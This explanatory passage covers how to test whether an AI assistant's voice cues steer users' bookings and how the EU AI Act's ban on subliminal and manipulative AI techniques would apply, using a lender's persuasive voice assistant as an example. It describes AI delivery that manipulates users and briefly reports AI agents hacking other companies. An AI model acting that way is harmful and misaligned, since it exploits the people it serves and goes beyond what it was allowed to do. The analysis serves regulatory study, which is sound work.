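The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

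The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An effect of 0.35, about the average in published priming studies, requires 128 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so an effect of 0.1 requires 1,570 people and one of 0.05 requires 6,280.

Effects on bookings can be even smaller. When about half of people say yes, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision is 0.5. A rise from 50% to 52% therefore has a d of 0.04, and detecting it takes about 9,800 people per group. If only 3% of users book, detecting a rise to 3.3% takes more than 50,000 per group. A company with millions of users could run that trial in days, but an outside researcher could not without the company's help.

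A company can test several cues on the same users by randomising each one independently. Half of the people who hear a rising pitch also hear a slower pace, as do half of the people who don't hear the rising pitch, so the company can separate the two effects. With 20 cues, the company should also divide the 5% significance threshold by 20 to limit false positives. This correction nearly doubles the number of people needed.

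Randomised trials can also test combinations of features that nobody has thought to list. One group hears the assistant's own delivery, and the other hears a fixed voice read the same words. If the first group more often books the hotel that the assistant favours, something in the delivery is responsible. The result would not identify the feature or show that it was manipulative, nor would it settle the legal question of what a regulator would have to prove.

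A trial that finds no effect does not necessarily mean the assistant has none. With 1,570 people per group, an estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.07. The company could rule out a large effect, but not a small one that would matter across millions of bookings.

### Personalised cues, slow effects and consent

An average can hide cues that the assistant adapts to each user. If it steers half of its users towards the first hotel and half towards the second, total bookings for each may not change. The company should therefore record which hotel the assistant favoured for each person and count how often they booked it.

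To test whether the personal fit matters, the company could give some users the delivery that the assistant chose for them and others a delivery it chose for someone else with the same favoured hotel. The average pitch, pace and smile would then be the same in both groups. Bailenson and Yee did something similar when they had their agent repeat the previous participant's head movements.

Cues that affect only some people are also harder to detect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 in everyone requires about 390 people per group. If only a quarter of users respond to the cue, the average effect falls to 0.05, and detecting it requires 6,280 per group. Testing the most susceptible users separately would help, but only if the company can identify them before the trial.

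Slow effects need longer trials. One evening's bookings can't show whether months of talking to a warm voice make someone stop comparing prices. The company would have to keep people in the same group for months and give both groups the same updates to the assistant. It would also have to count everyone it originally assigned, because if people who distrust the warm voice stop using the assistant, those who remain will make the voice look more persuasive than it is. Flash testing has a similar gap. ITU warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be risky even within the limits, and says the cumulative risk is unknown.

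Consent is especially difficult for cues that people don't notice. If the company tells the woman that it is testing pitch, she will listen for it. If it tells her nothing, it may influence her covertly, which is what the audit is supposed to prevent. As a compromise, the company could ask her beforehand whether she will take part in trials where the assistant's voice or appearance may vary. Afterwards, it should tell her exactly what it changed and let her withdraw her data and cancel the booking without charge.

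Removing a cue that customers already encounter is easier to justify than adding one, because removal exposes participants to no new influence. Early tests of new cues could use imaginary bookings, or two real hotels of similar price and quality, so that participants who are swayed lose little. Some harms are too serious for any trial. No company could test dangerous flashes on random viewers to see how many had seizures, so the limits on flashing are based on laboratory experiments and models.

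## The European Union's ban on subliminal AI techniques

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain subliminal techniques since 2 February 2025, but only where they impair people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A company whose trial showed that its assistant's voice raised sales would therefore not necessarily have broken the law. Since 2 August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies that violate the ban up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

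### The conditions

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a). It applies both to companies that supply an AI system in the EU and to those that use one. A system breaks the rule only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
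3. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define "subliminal techniques" or "significant harm". The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect, explain how the European Commission interprets both terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

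The Commission gives seven examples of subliminal techniques. Five use cues that people don't see or notice: a system might flash words or pictures during a video, play messages very quietly or beneath other sounds, hide one image inside another, create faint physical sensations, or use flashes and sounds that people can't detect at all. The other two are looser examples. A system might draw attention to one thing so that people miss another, or alter users' sense of time so that they become impatient or dependent. In both cases, users might perceive everything that matters and still not realise how it affected them.

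None of these techniques is illegal by itself. In one of the Commission's examples, an app openly uses subliminal techniques to teach a language to people who have agreed to it, which the Commission does not regard as manipulation. In another, a therapeutic chatbot uses them to help people stop smoking, which the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm.

Purposefully manipulative techniques include background sounds or images that make users anxious. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission says a system can break the rule without anyone intending it to, for instance by learning manipulation from human feedback. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the supplier took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

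### Causation and advertising

The European Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Authorities don't have to wait for the harm to happen. They can rely on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in practice. They should also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm. This approach draws on EU consumer law, where a practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision.

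A company could object that the AI Act requires more, because in Article 5(1)(a) the words "reasonably likely" apply to the harm, while the technique has to cause the decision. A court might accept this argument, especially since the Commission calls for a narrow interpretation of the bans because the fines are so high.

Ordinary advertising remains legal. According to Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission treats open, personalised recommendations that users can control as persuasion. It considers a system manipulative if it secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy, though such a system would still have to cause significant harm to fall under the ban.

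### A voice tuned to sell loans

Suppose a lender uses a voice assistant to offer three-year loans of €5,000 at 18% a year, charged monthly. A borrower repays about €181 a month, including about €1,500 in interest over the three years. The lender trains the assistant's delivery on completed applications. The words stay the same, but the new voice is slow and warm when it says "approved today" and brisk when it reads out the interest rate.

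The lender then randomly assigns 20,000 callers to the old voice and 20,000 to the new one. With the old voice 2,000 people take out a loan, and with the new one 2,200 do. The rise from 10% to 11% has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A regulator who obtained the lender's records would find some conditions much easier to prove than others:

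| What the regulator must show | Best evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The lender used an AI system | The product itself | Easy |
| The technique was subliminal or manipulative | Recordings and training records | Moderate |
| Callers were less able to make an informed decision | A test of what they understood | Hard |
| Some took a decision they would not otherwise have taken | The lender's trial | Easy for the group, impossible for most individuals |
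| Significant harm was likely | Repayment records | Hard |

The recordings would show that the delivery had changed, but callers could hear the voice, so the regulator would have to argue that callers did not recognise its effect or that the voice was manipulative. The lender might reply that it had trained the assistant to complete applications and that any manipulation was incidental. This defence would be weak if the lender saw the trial results and kept using the voice without checking for harm.

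To show that the voice impaired people's decisions, the regulator could ask callers for the loan's interest rate. If 80% of those who heard the old voice knew it and only 60% of those who heard the new one did, the case would be strong. If both groups knew it equally well, the lender could say that a pleasant voice had persuaded well-informed people. The regulator could answer that, under the Commission's guidelines, an informed decision requires understanding the system's possible effects on one's behaviour. Taken literally, this would make almost any unrecognised effect an impairment. But the Commission also requires the impairment to be substantial, and the new voice raised sign-ups by only one caller in 100.

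The law is unclear on whether that is enough. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group. Consumer law doesn't treat this as a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a particular percentage of people changed their minds. A court could therefore find that hurrying over the interest rate would mislead an average caller, even though most callers ignored the offer. The same conclusion would be harder to reach about warmth alone.

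Proving harm is the biggest obstacle. Interest is a normal cost of borrowing, and some of the extra 200 borrowers may have been glad of the money. Suppose that 5% of the usual borrowers and 10% of the extra ones can't repay. Then 100 callers who heard the old voice would default, and 120 who heard the new one would. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the trial that clearly detected the extra loans could easily miss the extra defaults. It would need about 86,000 callers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

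The regulator could argue instead that defaults were reasonably likely, given what lenders know about people who borrow on impulse. The number of people affected would help its case, but the Commission says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A small loss to each of a million borrowers might therefore not count, even if the total were large.

The case would be stronger if the lender's customers were already heavily in debt. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to desperate people in low-income areas. Under that article, the regulator would still have to prove distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the technique was hidden. Consumer law would probably be the easiest route, since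 it doesn't require significant harm.

### How broad the definition should be

In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, Bermúdez and colleagues argued that the technical meaning of "subliminal" was too narrow for a law about AI. They proposed that the term should cover any technique that aims to influence people who are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. This definition would include all three kinds of influence in the hotel example. They reasoned that a person can't resist an influence she doesn't recognise, whether or not she perceived the cue. The Commission's guidelines use almost the same three-part wording.

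Others tried to solve the problem by covering more techniques. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, following amendments from the European Parliament. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2024) draws on research from psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI could use, and proposes changes to strengthen Article 5(1)(a) and (b).

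A broad definition is difficult to test. Even for a masked arrow, researchers get very different results depending on how they measure awareness. Under the broad definition, a regulator might have to establish what people knew about their own reasons, which is even harder. Much ordinary advertising would also qualify as subliminal, because few people could explain exactly how a friendly voice or a well-lit photograph affects them. Regulators would then have to rely almost entirely on the ban's other conditions to separate legal influence from illegal influence.

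The word "subliminal" can also be applied too broadly. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) counts deepfakes, personality-based targeting and amplification by bots as subliminal methods. But people who watch a deepfake can see and hear all of it. They are wrong about whether it is real, so "deceptive" is a better description. Denemark's criticism that "significant harm" is ambiguous is more persuasive, and the loan example supports it.

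The best argument for defining "subliminal" strictly is that the final Act no longer needs a broad definition. If the term covered only cues that people can't consciously perceive, the lender's voice could still count as manipulative, and companies would know more clearly what to avoid. This argument depends on courts accepting the Commission's view that a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended it to be. If they reject that view, a voice that became manipulative by accident would be illegal only under a broad definition of "subliminal".

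### Bans that do not require proof of harm

Older broadcasting rules avoid most of these difficulties. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, whether or not they work or harm anyone. If an advertisement flashes a brand name too briefly to see, the regulator needs only the recording to prove a violation. The British and Australian bans that followed Vicary's announcement took the same approach.

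The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that one of the Commission's AI Act examples, images flashed during a video, connects the two laws. But under the AI Act, the regulator would also have to show that the flash substantially impaired people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. Such a case would probably fail because the evidence that masked words change people's choices is weak. The cues that best fit the word "subliminal" are therefore among the hardest to prosecute under the Act.

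An outright ban makes sense for hidden frames, and legislators could make an exception for people who consent. It would not work for tone of voice, because a ban on ordinary features of speech needs another condition, such as harm, to separate manipulation from normal conversation.

The AI Act now contains a ban that works more like the broadcasting rule. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which requires no proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm. A second new ban covers child sexual abuse material. Legislators could use the same approach for hidden frames.

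### Amendments and enforcement

Both new bans come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed some of the Act's other obligations. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it did not weaken any rule already in force. The ban on subliminal techniques therefore still applies.

National authorities enforce the bans, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gave a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* explains for the newest bans. No authority appears to have announced a case or fine under Article 5(1)(a) by early December 2026. The AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*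 (2026) reports that this followed incidents in which their agents hacked other companies.

The lack of cases is weak evidence of how common these techniques are. Authorities had been able to fine companies for only 16 months, and complaints are a poor way to find influence that people don't notice. The woman who booked the second hotel would have no reason to complain. Authorities can investigate without a complaint, but they would probably need the company's training records or trial results to find a voice like the lender's.

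### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies without proof that the system changed a decision or caused harm. The Act's explanatory text cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, as well as the unequal power between employers and workers and between schools and students.

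The European Commission interprets this ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, gestures and typing patterns, but not from the content of written text. The ban applies if a system concludes from a smile that someone is happy, but not if it only detects the smile. The Beijing office doors that opened for a smile might therefore have been legal in the EU if the system inferred nothing about how employees felt. The ban also does not cover systems that detect pain or tiredness, because the Act treats these as physical states.

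This ban stops a call centre from using AI to track its employees' anger, but not its customers' anger. The workplace rule also protects job applicants and contractors. A company could break the rule by filming raters who work in the EU and inferring from their faces how much they enjoyed each answer, unless the Act's exemption for research and development applied. The narrow medical exception does not allow employers to monitor stress or look for signs of burnout. Schools may use software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam, but not if it also infers whether they are anxious.

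The ban would not protect the woman booking a hotel, because she is a customer. The Act classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, but the Omnibus postponed the additional obligations this brings until 2 December 2027. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring intentions, so it might cover an assistant that predicts from her face whether she is about to leave without booking, even if it never labels her as disappointed. If the assistant secretly used that prediction to manipulate her, Article 5(1)(a) could also apply, but paying a little more for a hotel room is unlikely to count as significant harm.
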